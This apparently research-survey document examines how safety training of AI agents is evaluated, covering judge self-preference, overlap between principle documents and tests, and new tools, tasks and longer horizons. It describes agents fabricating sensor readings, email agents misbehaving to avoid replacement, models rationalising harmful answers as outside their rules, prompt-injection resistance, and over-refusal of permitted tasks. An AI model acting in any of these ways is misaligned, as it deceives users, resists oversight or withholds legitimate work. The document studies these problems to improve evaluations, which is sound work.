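Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied AI judges that grade models trained on answers from the judge itself or a related model. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, trained a copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and had both GPT-4o and Gemini compare the two students. On average, a student's win rate when its own teacher was the judge was 23.6% higher than the mean of its win rates under the two judges, equivalent to winning 62% of comparisons instead of 50%.

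The bias was smaller when the judge was only related to the teacher. It averaged 8.9% for judges from the same series and 2.8% for judges from an older series in the same family. It was close to zero when GPT-4o was paired with Llama 3.3, so it doesn't affect every pair of models. Questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, showed the least bias. A judge that only has to decide whether Tern entered a reading no sensor took should therefore be less biased than one that rates how honest Tern was.

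A before-and-after comparison doesn't remove this bias, because the agent learns to write like G during safety training. A judge related to G may therefore be more lenient after training than before, and that leniency could be mistaken for the improvement the developer expects. If the agent and the judge belong to the same family from the start, any leniency affects both measurements and should largely cancel out.

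Several studies have looked for that kind of family leniency:

- Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, found that judges of customer-service agents scored their own family 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale. The judges still ranked the 25 agents much as an objective measure of success did, with a correlation of 0.94 for the main judge.
- In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges gave their own family the largest advantage.
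- *CAREBench* (2026), which covers child safety, reports that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.
- *JailNewsBench* (2026) reports no significant bias when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 judged one another's fake news articles.

Hiding the agent's name from the judge helps little. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges favoured their own answers about as much when names were hidden as when they were shown. A better precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to the generator, or to have a second judge mark the same transcripts. Dixit used Gemini as a second judge because Claude had judged all the runs and might have been lenient towards the model trained on Claude's transcripts. The gap was similar with Gemini as judge.

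### Crossing the training and test generators

A developer can separate difficulty from the effect of a shared generator by training two agents. G and H, two models from different families, each write a training set and a test set to the same specification. The developer trains one agent on each training set and runs both agents on both tests. In this invented example, a judge from a third family marks everything, and the figures are misbehaviour rates:

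| | Test written by G | Test written by H |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40% | 50% |
| Trained on G's scenarios | 4% | 20% |
| Trained on H's scenarios | 12% | 16% |

H's test must be harder than G's, because even the agent trained on H's scenarios does worse on it. The rates before training also suggest this. A developer who had trained only on G's scenarios would see misbehaviour rise from 4% on G's test to 20% on H's, and might wrongly attribute all 16 points to the change of generator.

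Let *r<sub>GH</sub>* be the rate for the agent trained on G's scenarios and tested on H's, and so on. The shared-generator effect is the average amount by which a mismatch between training and test raises the rate:

*S* = ½[(*r<sub>GH</sub>* − *r<sub>HH</sub>*) + (*r<sub>HG</sub>* − *r<sub>GG</sub>*)] = ½[(20 − 16) + (12 − 4)] = 6 percentage points

Each pair of round brackets compares two agents on the same test, so a difference in difficulty between the tests cannot produce the result. To estimate that difference, we average each column over the two trained agents, which gives 8% for G's test and 18% for H's. So 10 points of the 16-point rise come from the harder test and 6 from the mismatch. If the agent trained on H's scenarios had instead scored 6% and 22%, *S* would be zero and difficulty would explain the whole rise.

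With 300 independent runs in each cell, the margin of error on *S* is about 4 points. With 100 it is about 6.5, so a 6-point effect could be chance. Runs from the same scenario family aren't fully independent. Results can also vary between training runs as much as they did for Dang and colleagues, so the developer should train each agent several times. When rates are close to zero, it is better to compare log-odds, as DevBench does, because a rate of 4% can fall by at most 4 points.

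A habit inherited from G would make the two trained agents differ on both tests. Dixit's comparison of Gemini's and Claude's transcripts is similar, but uses a single test that neither model wrote for the study. A judge lenient towards G's students would produce the same pattern, so the developer needs a second judge to tell the two explanations apart.

The design can miss a problem when G and H write alike. If both tend to include a kindly manager, *S* can be zero even though the agent behaves well only when the manager is there. A third column of human-written cases would help to reveal this. Tests from other generators seem to be a partial substitute. In *RoSE*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) trained small text classifiers on one generator's data and tested them on data from five others. In 20 of 33 comparisons, the average score correctly identified the generator whose training data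 worked best on human-written tests. The next best method did so in 12. The average score still missed the best generator in 13 comparisons, and the tasks were simple, such as recognising the topic of a sentence.

### What safety-training studies disclose

The main safety-training studies name some of the models that generated their data. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on data that Claude had written. Subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student models are closely related, as they were here. But Claude's authorship was not enough to produce the improvement. Claude wrote the advice data both with and without the final rewriting step, and the data helped far less without that step.

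That comparison can't show whether the improvement depends on Claude rewriting the answers. Another model might rewrite them just as well, or it might interpret the constitution differently. To find out, someone would have to give the same constitution and instructions to a model from another family and train on its rewritten answers.

Tice and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the article questions and the textbook questions. The similar gains on the two sets therefore show that the effect extended to new questions by the same model, but not that it would extend to questions by a person or another model.

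## When do training and test share too much of a principle's wording?

One model can write the training scenarios and another the test scenarios, with both working from the same principle document. For example, both sets might come from the sentence behind Tern's cases, which requires an agent to report its own errors to the people who rely on its work.

Training and test can share a principle's content, its wording, or an argument fitted to the tested case. The content is what the principle requires, however someone phrases it. The wording is a particular phrase, such as "the people who rely on its work", which can appear in the training data, the test's system message and the judge's criteria. A fitted argument works through the test's dilemma in advance. For example, a training document might cover everything in Tern's scenario except the vaccines, by explaining that an agent which finds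 a gap in a record just before a deadline will be tempted to fill it with invented figures, and that this is wrong because someone may act on them.

Whether shared content counts as leakage depends on the claim being tested. Some hold that it never does, because the developer trains on a principle so that the agent will follow it. Others hold that any sharing inflates the result, since a good score may only show that the agent remembers the relevant passage. If the claim is that the agent follows its document in new situations, training and test have to share the content, and only the situations need to be new. If the claim is that the agent behaves well even where its document gives no guidance, the test needs principles that training left out. Training on an argument fitted to the test case weakens both claims, because the developer has already solved the case for the agent.

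A very short document has little room for arguments fitted to particular cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Kundu and colleagues compared detailed constitutions with a single general principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The model with the single principle was quite well aligned, and it detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human feedback. Specific principles gave better control over the behaviours they addressed. Some of the benefit of a detailed document may therefore be limited to the cases its writers thought of.

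### Identical fine-tuning, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic documents about its spec, the document that sets out its principles, before fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour. They think examples alone often leave open what the model should learn, and that the synthetic documents can settle this.

Li and colleagues used fine-tuning chats that express preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. A model could learn from these chats to favour affordable things, American things, or just certain cheeses. They wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of a Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats. The model given the affordability documents then preferred affordable items in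 areas the training had left out, such as art, transport and fashion. The other model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Since the fine-tuning was identical, the documents must account for the difference. The cheese chats also contributed, because models trained only on the documents generalized less well. The tests were held out by subject but not by value, which suited the study because Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a stated value would spread to new subjects.

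A question that gives two prices tests whether a model favours cheaper goods, but the model could answer a question about "affordable" goods partly by recalling phrases from its training.

### A document about the tested temptation

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment tests in which an email agent faces replacement. The fine-tuning data were single exchanges without tools. The comparison method used conversations that followed the same spec and included the assistant's reasoning, but left out the documents. *G* is again the share of misbehaviour removed.

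| Model | Before | Comparison method | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% (*G* = 0.29) | 5% (*G* = 0.93) |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% (*G* = 0.74) | 7% (*G* = 0.87) |

The documents also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and method. With enough data, however, the comparison method also brought Qwen3's rate close to zero, at which point the test is too easy to show which model is safer.

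Li and colleagues call the test out-of-distribution because it involves tools and a long context, the agent has to discover the opportunity to misbehave for itself, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement. The test does differ from the training conversations in these ways, but it is not held out on principle, because the spec covers self-preservation and protecting one's goals, the same motives the test is designed to provoke. The spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't let the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about the model's own ending.

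Li and colleagues don't say in their blog post whether they wrote the spec with this test in mind, or whether they screened the documents for scenarios like those in the test. Screening would remove copied scenarios but not arguments tailored to the test. If the spec's writers had studied how models justify misbehaving in this test, the spec's explanations could amount to replies to those justifications. That would be a sensible way to correct a known fault, but the developer would need another test to support a broader claim. For example, arguments about fear of termination would have little bearing on Lynch and colleagues' newer scenarios, in which models mostly seemed to act on behalf of others.

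The comparison method's conversations follow the same spec, so both methods share content with the test, but the documents also discuss the reasons at length. The gap between 48% and 5% could therefore mean that explanations generalize well, or that these explanations suit this test. Repeating the whole procedure without the passages on self-preservation would help show which is true.

Knowing how much of the text the models retained would also be useful. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining* asked whether the models could recite their spec, and guessed that they couldn't because the documents discuss it without including it. Other pipelines put more of the original wording into training. Kutasov and colleagues told the model writing their documents to quote the constitution where that made sense, though they say the constitution doesn't directly mention their agentic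 tests. The overlap is greatest in the article questions OpenAI used, which are also the source of the training documents.

### Do reasons help more than rules?

Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for each, and a third divided each rule into many subrules. The two longer specs were the same length, and all three models trained on the same amount of data.

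Both additions reduced harmful behaviour on the agentic tests. Li and colleagues also looked for policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful:

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Extra text can't explain why reasons helped more than subrules. But reasons are also where a spec would naturally include arguments tailored to particular temptations, so the table doesn't show that reasons would help as much with a temptation the spec never discusses.

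A later experiment found much less benefit. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and preferring certain cheeses. The first constitution gave no reasons, the second said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other four rules from a rule to favour America. The three kinds of model differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty.

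The studies used different models, training and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. The kind of reason given may also matter. The third constitution tells the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason gives little help to an agent facing replacement, whereas the spec of Li and colleagues discusses that dilemma at length. If this difference explains the disagreement, giving reasons is not enough, and a developer can't assume that reasons that work against one temptation will work against another.

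Khursheed and colleagues also show that a test close to the document can reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere. After training, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American company. On an agentic misalignment test, the model whose constitution appealed to America took harmful actions about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, and the other two did so somewhat more often. Testing only the cheese and company preferences would have made the training look very successful.

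### When the judge's rubric comes from the same document

A rubric is the list of criteria a judge applies. If a developer copies it from the principle document, an agent can score well by repeating the document's phrases. Suppose Tern's rubric asks whether the agent "is transparent with the people who rely on its work and takes responsibility for its errors". Here are two invented reports:

> I want to be transparent with the people who rely on my work. This record is now complete, and I take full responsibility for its quality.

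> No readings from 02:00 to 06:00. I had paused the logger. Don't ship the batch until someone has checked the fridge.

In the first case, Tern has filled the gap with the previous night's readings, and in the second it has left the gap alone. A judge that only looks for the rubric's language in the reports may prefer the first case, but a judge that checks the log for readings no sensor took will fail the first.

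Training can teach phrases along with behaviour. Google DeepMind found that its synthetic chats often opened by validating the user's feelings, and that its trained models picked up the habit. When the researchers removed these chats and retrained, the share of such openings fell from 26% to 20%, but the model's score on a test of whether it endorses users' delusions stayed about the same. The phrasing apparently made little difference to that score, though the drop in openings was small and the pattern did not come from a rubric.

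Google DeepMind also measured recall separately from behaviour. It asked its models open questions, such as what three important values are, and had another model score each point in the answers from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the list of traits behind the training. The early document-trained models improved on this measure before they reliably showed the traits in conversation. Matching answers against that list is a fair way to measure recall, but a safety test scored the same way could show progress before the behaviour changes.

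Researchers don't seem to have measured directly how much a safety judge rewards phrases from its own rubric. A developer could measure this by having the same judge mark the same transcripts with two rubrics. One would be based on the principle document. The other would be written from a description of the harm to avoid, by someone who hasn't read the document or the training data. Suppose the judge fails 40% of runs with either rubric before safety training, but afterwards fails 4% with the document's rubric and 12% with the independent one. The 8-point difference could come from phrases the agent has learned, or from failures that the document doesn't mention. To find out, people would have to read the transcripts that got different verdicts.

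The developer can also have a model rewrite the agent's messages in plain language without changing the actions or facts, then grade the rewritten messages. If the score falls, the original phrasing was raising it.

### Withholding and reversing principles

Khursheed and colleagues tested what a rule against harm contributed by leaving it out of one model's constitution. They put their constitution-trained models through further reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers to one style of request. Halfway through, the models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b without the constitution training. By the end, the rates were about the same. The model trained without the rule resisted about as well as the others, so the temporary resistance did not depend on that rule.

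Something else in the training must have slowed the change, perhaps the other rules or just training on synthetic data. Telling these apart requires training data that contains no principles. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) produced such data from a handbook about careful work, which has no moral content. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 advice chats and stories based on Claude's constitution, and as many based on the handbook, using almost the same pipeline. They then used each set to train small add-ons for existing models.

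The add-ons trained on the constitution made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model better at resisting jailbreaks, while those trained on the handbook made it worse, so the generator's style can't explain the improvement. On an agentic misalignment test, the constitution add-ons almost eliminated leaking. They also made the model somewhat worse at calling tools, so some of the drop in leaking could come from lost ability. Because the handbook lacks the constitution's content, wording and arguments, the comparison can't show which of them helped.

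A test written without reference to the document provides another check. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short moral reflections based on a constitution into a model's pretraining data. They wrote one multiple-choice test from the constitution and built another from existing moral dilemmas whose scenarios and values the training had never targeted. Adding reflections throughout pretraining improved both scores, while adding them only at the end had little effect on the first test and none on the second. The two tests gave similar results here, which makes it less likely that the gain on the constitution test was just recall.

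Reversing a principle is a stricter check than withholding it, because the correct action changes while the situation stays the same. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) wrote 259 requests that put two values in conflict without naming either, such as a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional. They ran each request with each value given priority in turn, stating the priority in the system message either as a single instruction or as part of a longer constitution.

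Che and Wu studied how models represent values internally, and they put their principles in the prompt rather than the training data. But their design would also work for a trained agent. A developer could train two agents on documents that differ in one harmless detail, such as whether to report an error first to the customer or to the manager. If each agent follows its own document in new plots, the content has carried over. The cheese experiment uses much the same logic.

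Che and Wu also find that a simple predictor, given only which value the clause prioritizes and not the request, can predict whether the model will break the rule with an AUC of about 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. Developers of safety tests could run a similar check by giving a model the principle and a list of possible actions but no scenario. If the model usually picks the safe action, the test mostly measures whether an agent can match an action to the principle's wording.

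### Tests that the principle does not settle

An agent can know a principle and still argue that it doesn't apply. By the end of the opposing training, Khursheed and colleagues' models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b after the same training. Showing them the constitution again did not restore their earlier behaviour. Shared wording between training and test therefore does not guarantee a good score, but a test that an agent can pass by quoting the rule will not reveal this kind of reasoning.

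A harder version of Tern's case would require the agent to work out how the principle applies. Suppose the vaccines have already gone to a clinic, and the quality manager is away. Tern can recite that it must report errors to the people who rely on its work, but it still has to realise that these now include the clinic's nurses. Emailing the manager, which was correct in most training cases, is no longer enough.

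### Adding one kind of overlap at a time

A developer can combine several of these controls by training agents on documents that share progressively more with the test. These invented figures are misbehaviour rates on one test of error reporting, marked with an independent rubric:

| Training documents | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| A handbook without moral content, from the same generator | 37% |
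| The principle document without the rule on reporting errors | 27% |
| The same, with the rule restored in different words | 13% |
| The same, with an argument about gaps and deadlines added | 6% |
| The same, with the rule in the test's own wording | 4% |

The total improvement is 36 points. Format and style account for 3, the other principles for 10, the content of the tested rule for 14, the fitted argument for 7 and the exact wording for 2. The developer should cite the fall from 40% to 13% to support a claim that the agent follows a stated rule in new situations, and the fall from 40% to 27% for a claim about situations no rule covers.

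With 300 independent runs per row, the margin of error on the last step is about 3.5 points, so the 2-point effect of wording could be chance. Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. The shares also depend on the order in which the developer adds the ingredients, because an argument may help less once the agent already knows the rule well.

The third row is the hardest to get right. Deleting the sentence about reporting errors doesn't withhold that rule if the document also contains a general instruction to be honest, or if the training transcripts include an agent admitting a mistake. Baines and colleagues withheld two clauses of their trading charter from the fine-tuning examples but kept them in the documents, so their experiment tests whether a model follows rules it has seen only in documents. To withhold a principle completely, the developer has to remove it from the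 documents, the demonstrations and the criteria used to select them. Even then, the model will have learned from pretraining, to some extent, that errors should be reported, so the comparison also needs the first row.

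## When is a task, tool or environment new to an agent?

An agent that learned to report its errors in one workplace may later work in another, where it uses different software and can break different things. An environment is a set of tools and the records they read and change, and a task is what the user asks the agent to do there. Tools, environments and tasks can each be new while the others stay the same, and any of them can have a new name without otherwise changing.

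Researchers first studied how skilfully agents use new tools. In 2023, ToolLLM trained language models to call thousands of public web services and tested them at three levels: new instructions for tools seen in training, new tools from familiar categories, and tools from categories left out of training. The last is the strictest test, but the scores measured how well the model carried out the request. A model can learn how to use an unfamiliar payment service from its documentation, but not whether its user is allowed to make a particular payment.

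### Four ways a tool can be new

Suppose Tern trained with one command for emailing the quality manager and another for saving the temperature log. A test could change these tools in four ways:

| What is new | Example | What a failure would probably mean |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The email command has a different name but the same inputs and effect | If Tern stops reporting its errors, its openness depended on the old name |
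| Argument format | The email command takes a staff number instead of an address | Lack of skill: Tern tries to report the gap, but the message never arrives |
| Function | A new command estimates missing readings from the ones around them | Possibly a lack of safety: Tern presents estimates as real readings |
| Kind of consequence | Saving the log now releases the vaccines to clinics immediately | Lack of safety: Tern uses the command correctly and causes harm |

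New names and formats mainly test whether the agent can operate the tool, though renaming is also an easy way to detect a shortcut. New functions and consequences can change which action is safe. A developer who checks only whether the test's tool names are absent from training will miss a new consequence, because the command's name, inputs and immediate function can all stay the same. The test is fair only if the agent can discover the new effect from the tool's description or the records; otherwise, the agent may fail only because it lacked that information.

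*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) includes tests in which the consequences of an action change. Each task has four versions with the same tools and much the same workflow, but they differ in how risky the request sounds and whether the action is permitted. In one task, the agent adds a $50,000 invoice to a budget log. One version asks it to "inject a fabricated invoice", which is safe because the agent works only in an isolated copy used for testing. Another version describes the work as preparing for an audit, but the agent would commit fraud by putting an altered invoice into the company's real financial system.

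GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the harmful tasks that sounded routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that sounded risky. It would have looked almost perfect on a test with only harmful tasks. A test of a new consequence needs both harmful and permitted tasks, just as Tern's test needed a log with a harmless gap.

Google DeepMind noticed that an agent that has become worse at using tools can look safer than it is. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning with separate scores for tool choice, tool inputs, the final reply and helpfulness. For comparison, they trained a version of Qwen3-14B on pairs of better and worse responses. That version looked safer, with an average risk score of 11.8% on four safety benchmarks, compared with 24.8% for their own method. But it scored 0.2% on a test of tool calling, where the original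 model had scored 85.3%. Loye and colleagues rightly treat it as a failed training run. An agent confused by a new argument format could also get a good safety score because it uses tools badly.

Counting attempts as well as completed actions reduces this problem. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) counted both in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two models the same requests and rules, with and without a tool for transferring money. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger one. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never gave an answer that broke the rules. With it, the model made or attempted forbidden transfers in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed, and in 63% of cases when the request was plain. Mistral 7B did so in 0% to 76% of cases with the tool, but it also gave rule-breaking answers in up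 to 18% of cases without it.

Both models are fairly old, and the comparison is between what a model writes and what it does, not between familiar and unfamiliar tools. The comparison still adds to the evidence that good behaviour in chat may not carry over when a model is given tools.

### What do recent safety studies hold out?

Three recent training studies divide their data in different ways. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to resist prompt injections in the records a tool returns. In a second study, Yang and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and train an add-on model that rewrites the agent's reasoning before the agent acts. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains a computer-use agent, which looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard.

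| Study | What differs between training and test | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | 60 training environments and 28 test environments | The generation pipeline, its source datasets and all six ways of wording an attack |
| Yang and colleagues | Task families | The risk categories and the four-version design |
| Kang and colleagues | Source of the tasks: a synthetic pipeline for training, existing benchmarks for testing | Mouse and keyboard controls, and the task format of one benchmark |

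Mou and colleagues divided 191 generated environments into training and test candidates, then kept those in which an agent would come across a planted instruction during its work. They describe the two sets as disjoint, but a system for reviewing online shop products appears by name in both, though the two versions may have different code and records. Many of the test environments concern health care, and the training set also includes a patient record system and a pharmacy system. The split therefore supports claims about new environments better than claims about new subject areas.

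The attacks are less separate still, because the main experiment uses the same six wordings in training and testing. Mou and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they trained Qwen3-8B on three of the wordings and tested it on the other three:

| Training | Success rate of attacks in the three test wordings |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Ordinary tasks without attacks | 28.8% |
| Attacks in the other three wordings | 26.9% |
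| Attacks in all six wordings | 25.5% |

They conclude that resistance carries over to unseen attacks. But most of the fall also occurred when the training contained no attacks. Training on the other wordings lowered the rate by less than two more points, which could easily be chance in a benchmark of 87 tasks. The test wordings are also not entirely new. One begins with the same supposed message from the user as a training wording, and another repeats part of that message.

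The results on AgentDojo, which other researchers built, are better evidence of transfer. Training with attacks reduced the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo from 29.2% to 18.3%, while what appears to be the same attack-free training left it at 27.1%. On the 28 test environments, the two kinds of training differed by only about one point for this model. The smaller Qwen3-4B clearly benefited from attack training on both benchmarks.

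Human annotators checked 2,787 of Yang and colleagues' four-version families, and the evaluation used 1,000. The add-on's training examples came from a separate pool of families covering the same risk categories, such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. The leakage checks keep labels and answers out of the add-on's prompt, but they don't test whether a training family and a test family have similar plots.

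Across ten agents, the add-on raised completion of permitted but risky-sounding tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and avoidance of disguised harm by 5.4 points. Some of the gain in completion came from having a second model rewrite the reasoning. With GPT-5.5, an untrained add-on raised completion from 28.7% to 46.7%, but avoidance of disguised harm fell from 99.5% to 87.6%. The trained add-on raised completion to 57.8% and kept avoidance at 99.5%. This is good evidence that the training helps with new families in known categories. Showing that it helps with new categories would require a test that left a whole category, such as every fraud family, out of training.

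The idea of an unseen tool is hard to apply to a computer-use agent, because the agent controls every program with the same clicks and keystrokes. A click can close a window or delete an account. A developer therefore has to record which programs, screens and consequences are new to the agent, rather than which commands are.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 2,199 successful runs of ordinary tasks, 460 runs in which the agent avoided a hazard and still finished the task, and 81 refusals. The hazards were deceptive pop-ups, misleading text on the screen, fake websites, exposed passwords and malicious notes. They then tested the agent on OS-BLIND, where instructions look harmless but lead to harm in the situation where the agent carries them out. The agent avoided the harm in 66.3% of cases, up from 5.0%.

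The apparent broad transfer to new situations depends largely on 81 refusals, without which the agent avoided harm in only 13.0% of cases. OS-BLIND also counts a refusal or an accidental failure as avoiding harm. The agent evidently learned to stop more often, but the result is much weaker evidence that it can recognise an unfamiliar hazard, work around it and finish the task.

Training on a large number of tools does not establish that the test tools are new either. The training set in *RUBAS* covers 82 environments and 805 tools, which Loye and colleagues took from existing benchmarks and datasets. They tested the agents on four safety benchmarks. To tell whether the tools in those tests are unseen, a reader has to compare the four benchmarks with the sources of the training tools.

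### New runs of old tasks, and new tasks

Slutzky and colleagues distinguish tests on unseen trajectories from tests on unseen tasks, which developers often treat as the same. They define a task as a template, such as "create a new account with this name, phone number and state", and a trajectory as one run of it with particular details. An unseen trajectory is a new run of a task that was in training, while an unseen task is a template that was not in training. The 300 fresh Tern cases are all unseen trajectories of a single task that was in training.

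Their experiment with customer records measures both. The student, a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters, learned from recorded runs by GPT-5.2 in a simulated web browser. The safe teacher's instructions included a list of safety rules, such as a requirement to notify the user before saving personal details and another to warn the user before entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits. The unsafe teacher was given only the task. The student never saw the rules and had to infer them from what the safe teacher did.

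There were 30 tasks, of which 24 went to training and 6 to testing. Each had nine runs with different details. For the training tasks, the student learned from seven of the runs, and Slutzky and colleagues kept the other two for testing. The error is the percentage of steps at which the student's action differed from the teacher's, averaged over eight repetitions of the experiment:

| Where the student was tested | Safe teacher | Unsafe teacher |
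|---|---|---|
| Runs it had trained on | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| New runs of the training tasks | 16.48 | 15.77 |
| New tasks | 25.94 | 16.93 |

On new runs of old tasks, the student copied the two teachers about equally well. On new tasks, its error rose by 9.5 points with the safe teacher but only 1.2 with the unsafe one. A developer who tested only on new runs would have seen almost no sign that the safe teacher was harder to copy on new tasks.

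The new tasks differed little from the training tasks. Training and test used the same website, commands and rules, and all 30 tasks involved creating or updating one of five kinds of record. The gap was larger in the simulated quadcopter, where a new task is a new place to fly to. On new targets, the error with the two safe teachers was about six and eight times the error with the unsafe one.

These results may not apply to reinforcement learning, because the students learned only by imitation. A model with one billion parameters is also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might infer the rules more easily.

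The error measure is also a problem because it counts every action that did not exactly match the teacher's, not only safety violations. The safe teacher had to write warnings to the user, so a student that gave the right warning in slightly different words was marked wrong. This could explain part of the gap if wording is harder to predict on a new task. A missed warning also counted the same as a click on the wrong box. Some rules apply to only one kind of record, such as the rule about a due date that falls before the start date. If few training tasks called for that warning, the student may have had too few examples to learn it. Counting missed and unnecessary warnings separately would help distinguish these explanations.

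### Why safety may be harder to carry to a new task

Under the rules of the customer-records experiment, a small change in the task can move the safe teacher's warning from the end of the job to the beginning. For example, one task is to create a contact with a name and an email address, and another is to create a contact with a name and a job title. A teacher that ignores safety does nearly the same thing in both, except that it fills in a different second box. In the first task, the safe teacher has to notify the user just before saving the email address. In the second, it has to warn the user before filling in anything, because the new contact would have no phone number or email address.

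Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for linear control, the mathematics of steering a system whose next state depends in a simple way on its present state and the controller's action. A task is a matrix *Q* that sets how much each departure from the target costs. For each *Q* there is a best ordinary controller, *K*<sub>unsafe</sub>(*Q*), and a controller that does best under the worst disturbances, *K*<sub>safe</sub>(*Q*). The theorem compares how sharply the two can change as *Q* changes, using the Lipschitz constant:

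Lip(*K*<sub>safe</sub>) ≥ *c* · Lip(*K*<sub>unsafe</sub>), where *c* = *α*³ / [‖*A*‖ (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*<sup>−1</sup>‖)]

Here ‖*A*‖ measures how strongly the present state carries over to the next, ‖*B*‖ how strongly actions affect the next state, and ‖*R*<sup>−1</sup>‖ how lightly actions are penalised. *α*, which is at most 1, measures how closely the strongest directions of these effects line up. With the values in one of the paper's simulations (‖*B*‖ = 0.5, ‖*R*<sup>−1</sup>‖ = 1 and *α* = 0.9), *c* is about 0.24/‖*A*‖. If ‖*A*‖ is 0.05, the map from task to safe controller can change at least 4.9 times as sharply as the map from task to ordinary controller.

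The reason is clearest when ‖*A*‖ is small. The system then settles largely by itself, so the ordinary controller has little to do whatever the task is, but the best protection against a disturbance can still depend heavily on which departures are heavily penalised.

If ‖*A*‖ is 0.3, *c* is only 0.81, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe map is the steeper one. But in the simulations, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe controller, even in systems that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. A neural network trained to reproduce the controllers also did far worse with the safe ones. In ten-dimensional systems, its error on new tasks was about 90 times as large as with the ordinary controllers, although its error on the training tasks was lower.

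The theorem covers only linear control, and even there an agent may rarely encounter tasks near the point of sharpest change. But the theorem does show that poor transfer need not be caused by the training method, since an agent that matches the safe controller perfectly on every training task may still have learned too little about the tasks in between.

### Can success on new tasks stand in for safety?

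If an agent completes 90% of its tasks in an unfamiliar environment, the share of its runs with a safety violation could still be anything from 0% to 100%, because it can act safely or unsafely whether it completes a task or fails. To infer safety from success, a developer would need evidence that the two are correlated.

The evidence for that is mixed. In *ToolHazard*, GPT-5 resisted four of the six attack wordings better than the older GPT-4.1, tied on one and did worse on the other. Skill can plausibly help with safety, since an agent that understands a tool's description is more likely to foresee its effects. But DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out the attacker's instructions more than 70% of the time under four of the wordings, even though it completed more of its users' tasks under attack than any other model on most of them.

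Kang and colleagues come closest to testing the inference directly. They trained their computer-use agent only on successful runs of ordinary tasks. Its success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work whose tasks were outside the training set, rose from 41.8% to 49.0%, but its rate of avoiding harm on OS-BLIND rose only from 5.0% to 6.7%.

A success score can miss the difference even within a single task. If the vaccine firm scores Tern on whether a complete temperature report arrives by five o'clock, the report with four hours of invented readings passes, and the honest report with a gap in it may fail.

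## What counts as a longer task than the agent was trained on?

Tern's training tasks took 5 to 15 steps, but an agent at a real vaccine firm might take hundreds before anyone checks its work. A developer who claims that safe behaviour carries over to longer tasks has to say what "longer" means, because a task can be long in one respect and short in another. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three things they think researchers routinely confuse: the number of steps a task requires, the number of tokens a model can attend to at once, and whether a system keeps information between sessions.

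Safety also depends on the number of risky decisions, meaning points at which the agent could do harm. Here are two invented tasks for Tern:

| | Read a 300-page inspection file, then release or hold one batch | Complete 200 short temperature reports, each with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 2 | 400 |
| Tokens in context by the end | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| Human working time | 10 hours | 10 hours |
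| Risky decisions | 1 | 200 |

Both tasks would take a person ten hours, but one has 200 times as many risky decisions as the other. Measured by tool calls, the inspection task is shorter than any task Tern was trained on.

Human working time is the best-known measure, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it to track progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that human working time measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent works. Under METR's rules, the 200 reports would count as a three-minute task done 200 times, because many people could split the work. The measure is least certain for long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

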